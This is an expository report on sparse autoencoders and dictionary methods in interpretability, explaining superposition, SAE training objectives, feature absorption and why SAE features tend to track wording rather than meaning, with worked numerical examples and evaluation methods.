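# Sparse dictionary methods for separating semantic from surface features in neural network activations

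## What are sparse dictionaries, and what are semantic and surface features?

Sparse dictionary methods express a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers use them in the hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as a city, a programming error or a change of plan. The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a bigger one. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety, where people want to know what a model has learned without relying only on what it writes.

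Many items in such a list respond to the wording, punctuation or layout of a text rather than its meaning. Someone searching a model for signs that it reconsiders its plans may instead find an item that responds to the word "wait".

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the list at any layer as the token's starting list plus all the updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Some updates carry information from earlier tokens, so the list for the word "it" can come to hold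 information about what "it" refers to.

An activation here is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in early SAE work, an activation in the residual stream has 512 entries. We can picture it as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space, which is useful because most of the ideas below concern the directions of these arrows.

### Why not read the neurons one by one?

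An activation is often hard to interpret one number at a time. In some parts of a layer, each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, and researchers call each of those positions a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

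One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is possible because, although an n-dimensional space can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of directions that are *nearly* perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with n.

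Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference between them. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour's direction. If features are rare, two neighbours seldom occur together, and the network can filter out small false readings.

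That demonstration used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far it carries over to real ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers dispute it. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

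They explain this with a calculation in which four equally common situations are each followed by a different next token, and one neuron is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for situation A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but is otherwise left with three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it turns on for both A and B, the model is left with two equally likely tokens in every case, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The hypothesis was the original reason to try dictionary methods, but they don't depend on it being right. Barez and colleagues note that the methods can find readable features where no superposition exists.

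### The sparse autoencoder

A dictionary here is a set of directions in activation space, and each direction is a feature. The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The idea comes from the study of vision. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) showed that an algorithm that rebuilds patches of natural images from a few learned elements produces edge-like elements resembling the responses of cells in the visual cortex.

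An overcomplete dictionary can rebuild the same activation in many ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule is sparsity, meaning that only a few features may be active at once. In its standard form an SAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training drives down:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix E, adds learned offsets b, and replaces negative results with zero (the function ReLU). The result, z, lists the strength of each of the m features on this token. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, which is a column of the matrix D, then sums the results and adds a fixed offset c to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The first part of the loss is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty,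 whose weight λ the researcher sets.

Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1 when training an SAE. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate, without increasing sparsity.

Older dictionary methods search for the best combination of features separately for each input. An SAE estimates the feature strengths in a single pass, which takes little enough compute to be practical for billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues preferred this weaker method partly because a more powerful search might recover features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot read out.

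Suppose a dictionary has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Two descriptions rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly. One uses (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2, and the other uses (1, 0) at strength 1.2 and (0, 1) at strength 1.6. Both have zero reconstruction error, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. The penalty is lower for the first, whose strengths add up to 2 rather than 2.8, so training favors the single feature.

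The arithmetic does not show which description is true of the network. Even if the network tracks two separate properties along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they often occur together in these proportions, the penalty would still favour a single feature for the combination. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

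### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The penalty in the loss above is the L1 penalty. Most newer SAEs replace it with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once, on average. This limit is called the sparsity budget.

- L1 charges for the total strength of all active features, which pushes weak ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero.
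- BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more than k features and others fewer.

The L1 penalty makes every active feature too weak. In the small example, with λ at 0.4, the best strength for the direction (0.6, 0.8) drops from 2 to 1.8, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave this shrinkage as one reason for moving to TopK. Another was that TopK sets the number of active features directly, which avoids searching for a λ that produces it.

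TopK uses the same number of features on every token, however much or little there is to describe. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number vary and found that their SAE activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. One cluster of low counts came from the marker that opens every text, before the model has read any of the text itself. Under BatchTopK, whether a feature activates depends on which other texts are in the batch, so after training they replaced the rule with one fixed threshold. A fourth common design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

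### Density and variance explained

Descriptions of dictionaries often report the fraction of variance explained, which measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. In the example, if the average activation were (0, 0), the weakened feature of strength 1.8 would leave a squared error of 0.04, compared with 4 from guessing the average, and so would explain 99% of the variance.

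A feature's density is the share of tokens in a reference corpus on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 50 tokens in 10,000 has a density of 0.5%. Features whose density is practically zero are "dead" and take up room in the dictionary without describing anything.

Neither number measures whether a feature is meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly with one feature per token, by having a direction for each activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. Variance explained can also make an SAE look better than it is, because the small part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild can matter a good deal to the model's predictions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of their largest SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10%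 of GPT-4's compute.

### The first dictionaries for language models

Two papers that trained SAEs on language models appeared within a few weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, their features were easier to describe than single neurons, random directions or the output of older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

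In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this would work on a model that people used. It applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 with only 7% dead. Later work has included sharing ready-made dictionaries for open models and developing new designs, such as nested dictionaries with features ranging from broad to narrow.

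### How features get their labels

An SAE is trained without labels, so each feature it learns is a direction with no description attached. Researchers usually label a feature by running a large corpus through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and asking a language model to write a short description of what those passages have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that label a feature using the words it makes the model more likely to write.

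Cunningham and colleagues checked their labels by giving each description back to a language model and asking it to predict where the feature would fire on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Here are the first five features of one of their dictionaries, in the arbitrary order in which they came:

| Label written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
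| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The two labels with the best scores are about a letter and a digit, while the label about legal subject matter scores poorly and the one about actions scores worse than chance. Five features are too few to prove a general pattern.

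A label can also score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues recall a feature that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the feature fired, and the score gave little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the feature did not fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis about when a feature will fire, which seems sensible. The survey grades a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples where the feature fires strongly.

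### Surface features and semantic features

Consider two sentences:

"The route is blocked; let's return and try another."

"Please wait by the entrance."

In the first sentence, the speaker backtracks, giving up one course of action and going back to choose another, without using the word "wait". The second sentence contains the word but no backtracking. A feature that fires on "Please wait by the entrance" but not on the sentence about the route is a surface feature, meaning that wording, punctuation, syntax or format alone explains when it fires. A feature with the opposite pattern is a semantic feature, which follows a meaning, topic or function across different wordings.

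"Wait" is a useful example because models that write out their reasoning before answering often use it when they go back on a step. In such text, a feature for the word and a feature for backtracking would fire in much the same places, and their strongest examples would look alike. "Wait, that can't be right" sets off both. Only text that contains just the word or just the backtracking can show which of the two a feature responds to.

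In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned this into three explicit requirements for a feature that supposedly represents reasoning. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because it contains a stock phrase like "therefore" or "let us consider". It must also stay stable when someone rewrites the passage in another tone or vocabulary without changing its logic. A feature for the word "wait" can easily meet the first requirement, as Ma and colleagues point out, but fail the other two. The requirements apply to other subjects with little change, though they are strict, and a feature may meet them only partly.

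The distinction between semantic and surface features is one of degree. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires on some apostrophes, while two other features fire on those in "I'll" and "don't". All three are surface features, but each depends on context as well as the character itself. A feature that fires on the word "bank" only in passages about finance is more semantic, because it depends on the topic as well as the word.

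A feature's top examples are also not enough to place it on this scale. The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the passages that Templeton and colleagues print for it all contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge". Based on those passages alone, the feature might detect only that phrase. Better evidence that it represents the bridge itself is that it also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text, and fires weakly on similar bridges and other nearby sights.

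A semantic feature can track a topic or something the model is doing, and an investigator may need to tell these apart. Templeton and colleagues found features connected with lying and deception, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature that fires whenever a text discusses deception, however the text is worded, is semantic by the definition above, but it isn't evidence that the model deceives anyone.

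Language models need surface features because they are trained to predict the next token, which requires keeping track of spelling, punctuation and open brackets. When Cunningham and colleagues set their apostrophe feature to zero inside the running model (an ablation), the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as expected if the model uses the feature to write possessives and words like "let's". Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a feature for a word need not stay active when that word is replaced. This counts as failing a paraphrase test only if someone has labelled the feature as something else.

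Whether a surface feature is useful depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that mark which language a text is in. A system that searches documents in many languages by meaning works better without them, because a French and a German text on the same subject should count as similar. Someone who wants a model to answer in French needs features of this kind and will try to strengthen them.

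## Why do ordinary sparse autoencoders favour surface features?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE, and a language model judged that only 17.2% followed a meaning or function across different texts. Not all the rest were surface features, since some fitted no clear rule. Researchers have proposed several causes for the low share of semantic features, which can act together. Most concern how SAEs train, and one concerns how people choose which features to read. A simpler possibility is that the model the SAE is trained on holds little except surface patterns.

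### The loss treats every token separately

The SAE loss consists of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, and neither measures meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recovering a particular structure is a separate aim from reconstruction and sparsity. An SAE therefore learns a semantic feature only if that feature helps it rebuild activations efficiently.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might combine directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The first two describe what the word refers to, and the last two describe the word itself. If an SAE can use only three of them, it does best to leave out the weakest, whether that is semantic or surface. If the directions are perpendicular, including one lowers the squared error by the square of its strength, so a direction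 at strength 3 lowers it nine times as much as one at strength 1. Wherever spelling and grammar are strong in an activation, they therefore use some of the limited number of active latents that could have represented meaning.

Meaning lasts longer than wording, but the standard SAE loss does not take this into account. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) gives the example of a sentence about how plants turn sunlight into energy. A feature for plant biology could stay active through the whole sentence, while a feature for plural nouns would fire only at "plants". A standard SAE treats each token separately during training. With an L1 penalty or a TopK limit, shuffling the activations of an entire corpus would not change the loss of any possible dictionary. The loss therefore gives no extra reward to a feature that stays on for a 50-token paragraph over one that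 fires just as strongly on 50 unrelated tokens.

Bhalla and colleagues searched one public dictionary for features about the word "the" and list more than 50. That is a lot for one word, but less than 0.2% of the dictionary's more than 32,000 features. The list is an example of the problem, and we can't tell from it how common surface features are overall.

The loss ignores meaning, as its formula shows. This favours wording only if wording accounts for more of a typical activation than meaning does, which can't be determined from the formula. The best evidence comes from changing what the SAE reconstructs. When Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary on activations averaged over whole passages, keeping the model, text and dictionary size the same, the share of semantic features roughly doubled. The choice of target therefore matters a good deal, although most features still failed the test.

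### A stable cue survives sparsity better than varied behaviour

Ma and colleagues proved that sparsity can favour a cue word over the behaviour that accompanies it, even if the dictionary already contains all the right directions. They model an activation from a piece of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and b scales it. The vector g varies randomly over k−1 further directions, v₂ to vₖ, which are perpendicular to one another and to v₁. Each of its coordinates has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(k−1), so the squared length of g averages 1 regardless of k.

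The dictionary consists of these k directions, so without a penalty it would rebuild h perfectly. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best feature strengths can be found separately for each coordinate, because the directions are perpendicular. The solution moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 in magnitude to zero. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses only a small fraction of its size. The coordinates of the varying part have a typical size of b/√(k−1), which shrinks as k grows. Once that size is well below λ/2, nearly all of them are set to zero.

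The theorem puts a limit on how much survives. Let u = λ√(k−1)/(2b), which is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the typical size of a coordinate. Then the expected energy that the code recovers from the varying part, meaning the sum of its squared strengths, is at most

b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u

Take a = b = 1, so that the cue and the varying part begin with the same energy on average, and let λ be 0.3. The cue keeps a strength of 0.85, or 72% of its energy. The fate of the varying part depends on how many directions it covers:

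| Directions (k−1) | u | Upper limit on surviving energy | Exact expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | none (the formula gives over 100%) | 60% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 17% | 4.6% |
| 400 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the expectation, calculated directly in the same model, and shows that the theorem's limit is loose. About 13 directions are active on a typical input when there are 100 in total, but only about one is active when there are 400.

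Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK with K active features. The recovered share of the varying part is at most K/(k−1) × (2 log(2(k−1)) + 2). If K is 5 and the varying part covers 400 directions, the five active features almost certainly include the cue, and at most about 19% of the varying part is recovered. To keep a fixed share of the behaviour, K has to grow almost in proportion to the number of directions.

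Sparsity favours whatever has a single stable direction, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a meaning can have one too. The theorem therefore explains a preference for surface features only where the wording is stable and the behaviour takes many forms. That seems plausible for reasoning, which people can phrase in many ways, but less plausible for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge. The theorem takes the number of directions as given, so we can't use it to determine which case applies.

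The random variation in the model also has no recurring patterns. Real reasoning probably does, and an SAE could assign a feature to each. Ma and colleagues describe their model as intentionally simplified, since they analyse an ideal sparse code rather than the training of a real SAE. They present it as motivation for their experiments, in which inserting a few words into ordinary text activated many supposed reasoning features. This result fits the theorem but could have other causes.

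### Specific features absorb general ones

A different problem arises when one feature can occur only together with a more general one. For example, every token "short" starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that an SAE tends to stop using the general feature wherever the specific one is present, an effect they call feature absorption.

This is because the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined feature than for two separate ones. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1 on the token "short". Using two features gives a penalty of 2λ, while using a single feature halfway between them gives only about 1.41λ. Training therefore moves the direction of the "short" feature towards "starts with S" and stops the general "starts with S" feature from activating on that token. If the sparsity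 budget is fixed instead, the same change allows another feature to be active.

Chanin and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only alongside a more common one, and left the other two unchanged. The SAE still recovered those two, but its latent for the common feature now fired only when the rarer feature was absent, and its latent for the rarer feature combined the directions of both.

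They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature in a public SAE for the model's fourth layer looked like a detector for tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the model's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much information about the letter. Ablating the "short" feature on this token disrupted the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared.

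Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and when fewer features were allowed to be active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect.

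The link to *surface* features is less direct. Absorption favours specific features over general ones, and both features in the example above are about spelling. But many specific features belong to single words or phrases. Suppose the phrase "Wait, that can't be right" appears in the training text only when the text backtracks. A feature for the phrase could then absorb the direction for backtracking, and the general backtracking feature would remain in the dictionary but miss some of the most obvious cases. This is an extrapolation, since Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on first letters, where the right answer is known for every token. The argument also applies only to phrases that always imply backtracking, which the word "wait" alone does not.

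If the implication runs both ways, the two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, says that no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably tell such features apart without further assumptions. For example, if every "wait" in the training data marked a change of plan in a worked solution, there would be no reason for an SAE to learn separate features for the word and the change of plan. There would be a reason if the data also included text about people waiting for buses.

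### A small sparsity budget blends related features

An SAE can also mix up features that only tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this to sparsity budgets that are too small for the data. They built artificial activations from five known features, with two present on average, and made one of the five tend to occur alongside each of the others. An SAE with a budget of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with a budget of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and its entries for the other four features each picked up part of the one they tended to occur with.

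Reversing the correlation gave the four features a negative portion instead. In a language model, this could mean that a feature for French poetry contains a negative portion of the Harry Potter feature, only because the two subjects rarely appear together.

Training produces these blends because they rebuild activations better. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited two dictionaries to five active features. The correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the incorrect one that training produced had an error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training moves away from it wherever it begins. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they rebuild activations at a given sparsity, and by that standard they would have rejected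 the correct dictionary. A limit that was too high also produced blends, though many features remained correct.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with different numbers of active features per token on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They then tested how well a few features from each SAE could predict labels in more than 100 classification tasks. SAEs with around 200 active features per token did best. Many public SAEs, including some for much larger models, use fewer than 100.

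The figure of 200 isn't a general rule. In the earlier study of first letters, also on Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest single features from SAEs with 25 to 50 active features in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warned that the best number varied from letter to letter. The two studies used different SAEs and measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw signs that the same number of active features can be too large for some features and too small for others.

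A low limit on active features per token makes an SAE blend any features that are correlated, so it does not explain why SAEs favour wording over meaning. It does make the two harder to separate, since a feature for "wait" that also partly represents backtracking could be mistaken for a purely surface or purely semantic feature. It also complicates the comparison Bhalla and colleagues use to argue against standard SAEs. Their standard SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B allowed 20 active features per token, about a tenth of what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for SAEs of the same type at that layer. Some of the noise that Bhalla and colleagues attribute to the token-by-token loss may therefore come from the low limit.

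### Rankings put strong and frequent features first

A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so people usually rank them and read the top of the list. Suppose that in a passage of 64 tokens, a feature for the word "wait" fires once at strength 10, while a feature for backtracking fires at strength 2 on every token. The "wait" feature ranks first by highest strength (10 versus 2), but the backtracking feature ranks first by total strength (128 versus 10).

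Ma and colleagues studied a common method for finding reasoning features. They recorded each feature's highest strength in each 64-token stretch of text, compared stretches of reasoning with stretches of ordinary web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference relative to their normal variation. Using the highest value keeps long texts and repeated words from inflating the score, but a single "wait" is enough to give a stretch its full score. Two other rankings, including one based on how often each feature fired, led to similar results. The problem therefore extends beyond rankings based on strength, because reasoning and web text differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning, and any comparison between them will pick up both.

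Ranking features by their average strength also favours those that fire on nearly all text. Bhalla and colleagues compared chatbot replies that people had rejected with the ones they had chosen instead, and ranked features by how much more strongly they fired, on average, in the rejected replies. The feature labelled "the word the" came eleventh, two places above the one for violent or aggressive behaviour, even though they had designed the dictionary to bring out meaning. Giving less weight to features that fire often (those with high density) is one way to lower their rank.

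Wang and colleagues found that a small group of features can dominate any ranking by strength. In their standard SAE, firing strength was as concentrated as if fewer than 6.5% of the features in use shared all of it equally. This explains why the same features keep turning up, but not why they are surface features, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the dominant features track wording.

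Ranking also can't explain the low share of semantic features in the dictionary as a whole. Wang and colleagues drew their sample of 1,000 at random, and the share was still only 17.2%. Ranking can, however, make an existing imbalance look worse, or hide the semantic features that a dictionary does contain.

### Could the model itself hold only surface patterns?

A language model might learn to predict the next token using little more than statistics about words, in which case SAE features would accurately reflect what is in its activations. Bhalla and colleagues raise this possibility but think the methods are more likely at fault. Failing to find semantic features does not settle the question because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, the cause could lie in the activations, the limits on the dictionary, the training data or the way the encoder computes feature strengths.

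The activations seem to contain more than surface patterns, because changing the SAE helps recover semantic features. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary on passage averages and found more semantic features than with dictionaries trained token by token. When they removed the usual cue words from backtracking passages, their dictionary still detected 66% of the passages, while features from the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The test was hard on the token-level features, because the removed words included those they had responded to.

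Another reason for caution is that an average over a passage can contain information that no single activation does, just as a list of all the words in an article can reveal its topic even though no single word does. Better features from averages are therefore weak evidence about what the model represents at any one token.

Bhalla and colleagues' dictionary avoids this objection because its encoder reads one activation at a time. During training, an extra term in the loss encourages some of its features to behave similarly on neighbouring tokens. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the subject of exam questions, such as European history or medicine, from the feature strengths on individual tokens. The classifiers did considerably better with this dictionary than with standard SAEs, both on Gemma 2 2B and on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The encoder's only input is the activation,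 so the activation must already have contained information about the subject. In plots for Pythia-160M, the raw activations grouped by a mixture of subject and grammar, whereas the features of standard SAEs grouped mostly by part of speech.

The rival explanation therefore fails for topics, but the case is less clear for reasoning, plans and intentions, which are harder to infer from a text's subject. A model could represent at every token that a passage is about genetics without representing a change of plan. Ma and colleagues leave open another possibility, that a model does represent its reasoning but spreads it over many features, or stores it in a form that sums of directions cannot capture. The activations would then contain the information, but no single feature would track it.

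## How can one test whether a feature tracks meaning or wording?

The passages that activate a feature most strongly often contain both the meaning and the wording in question, so a label based on them can be wrong. For example, a language model might label a feature "backtracking" when the feature actually fires on the word "wait", because nine in ten passages with that word also contain backtracking.

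The usual way of scoring labels would not expose the mistake. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a language model 100 passages, 50 on which a feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not, and had it tell them apart using only the feature's label. If 1% of the random passages backtrack without the word "wait", the label "backtracking" would lead the model to the right answer for 45 of the 50 passages on which the feature fires and nearly all of the random ones, so the wrong label would score more than 94%.

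Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label based on such passages describes when a feature fires, but not how its firing changes the model's computation.

### Label scores for networks that have learned nothing

One can test whether a score reflects what a model has learned by also calculating it for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the larger models, the labels for the random copies' features scored about as well as the labels for the trained models' features. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the model fresh random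 numbers in place of every token.

A likely reason is that a random network still responds similarly to the same token each time, so an SAE can find features for single tokens, which are easy to label and should therefore get high label scores. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads across different tokens. A feature that fires only on "wait" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. The average rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, which fits a dictionary full of single-token detectors.

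Korznikov and colleagues ran a different control, using a normally trained model but keeping part of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The labels for this SAE's features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

This control shows that label scores are a crude measure, but not that trained features are no better than random ones. A feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that starting direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and the encoder was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7.

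### Reading tokens from the weights

Entropy also works as a quick check on a single feature. A value near zero suggests a surface feature, but a high value is only weak evidence that the feature tracks meaning, since a surface feature for tokens that start with S would also activate on thousands of different tokens.

Liu and Deng propose a check that needs no text. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into predictions, to find the tokens that the feature makes more likely. A similar calculation with the encoder gives the tokens that activate the feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", which all relate to cold but are spelled differently. Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which all start with the same two letters.

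To test whether these lists are meaningful, Liu and Deng ablated features with a coherent list on the prompts where they fired most strongly. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the prediction of the listed token more than ablating a comparable feature without a coherent list. They call features with coherent lists "semantic", but their criteria include similar spelling, so many would count as surface features in this report. The lists are also least useful for the features that matter most to an investigator, such as a feature for backtracking, which may not consistently promote any set of tokens.

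### How well does a feature separate classes of text?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how well a feature's strength separates known classes of text, such as news about sport, business, science and world affairs. For k classes, let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of the feature's strength in each class, and let M be their average. The score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance:

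D = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k )

Here H is the entropy of a distribution in bits. D is 0 if the feature behaves the same way in every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For example, with two classes and a feature that is either on or off, D is 0.73 if the feature is on for 90% of the sport stories and 10% of the business stories, and 0.17 if the shares are 60% and 40%.

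On the news stories, the average score was 0.37 for the individual entries of Gemma 2 2B's activations, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Part of that gain may arise because Fereidouni and colleagues give a feature the full score of 1 whenever it fires in only one class, even if it fires on only one story. Large dictionaries have many rare features, whereas the entries of an activation are almost never exactly zero. But in the 2025 preprint of the same work, the average for positive and negative film reviews fell from 0.39 to 0.22 with the larger SAE.

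The score also doesn't show why a feature separates two classes. A feature for the word "goalkeeper" would distinguish sport from business very well. To test whether a feature tracks meaning, we need classes that differ in meaning but not in wording.

### Varying meaning and wording separately

The simplest design has four kinds of text:

| | Backtracks | Does not backtrack |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "wait" | "Wait, that's wrong. Try the other door." | "Please wait by the entrance." |
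| Does not contain "wait" | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | "The entrance is on the left." |

Suppose a feature's average strength is 9 in text with both the word and backtracking, 8 with the word alone, 1 with backtracking alone, and 0 with neither. Adding the word raises the average from 0.5 to 8.5, while adding backtracking raises it only from 4 to 5. The feature mostly tracks the word, although its strongest examples would all contain backtracking.

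An exploratory study on the forum LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, used a design of this kind on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. It extends *A black box made less opaque part 2*, which covered only GPT-2 Small. The test set has 688 texts in 241 groups. In most groups, the texts have the same content but differ in form, such as a piece of mathematics written in symbols, in words or as prose. For each combination of topic and form, the study identified "specialist" features that fire selectively on it.

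Features specialized for different forms of the same topic overlapped little. The number of shared features divided by the number in either set averaged 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B. Two sets of ten features that share three would score 0.18. About a third of the pairs shared none. But when the study compared texts by all their active features, texts on the same topic were more similar than texts on different topics. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarities were about 0.5 and 0.14, respectively. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, at 0.13, and texts grouped by topic only in the last of the four layers tested.

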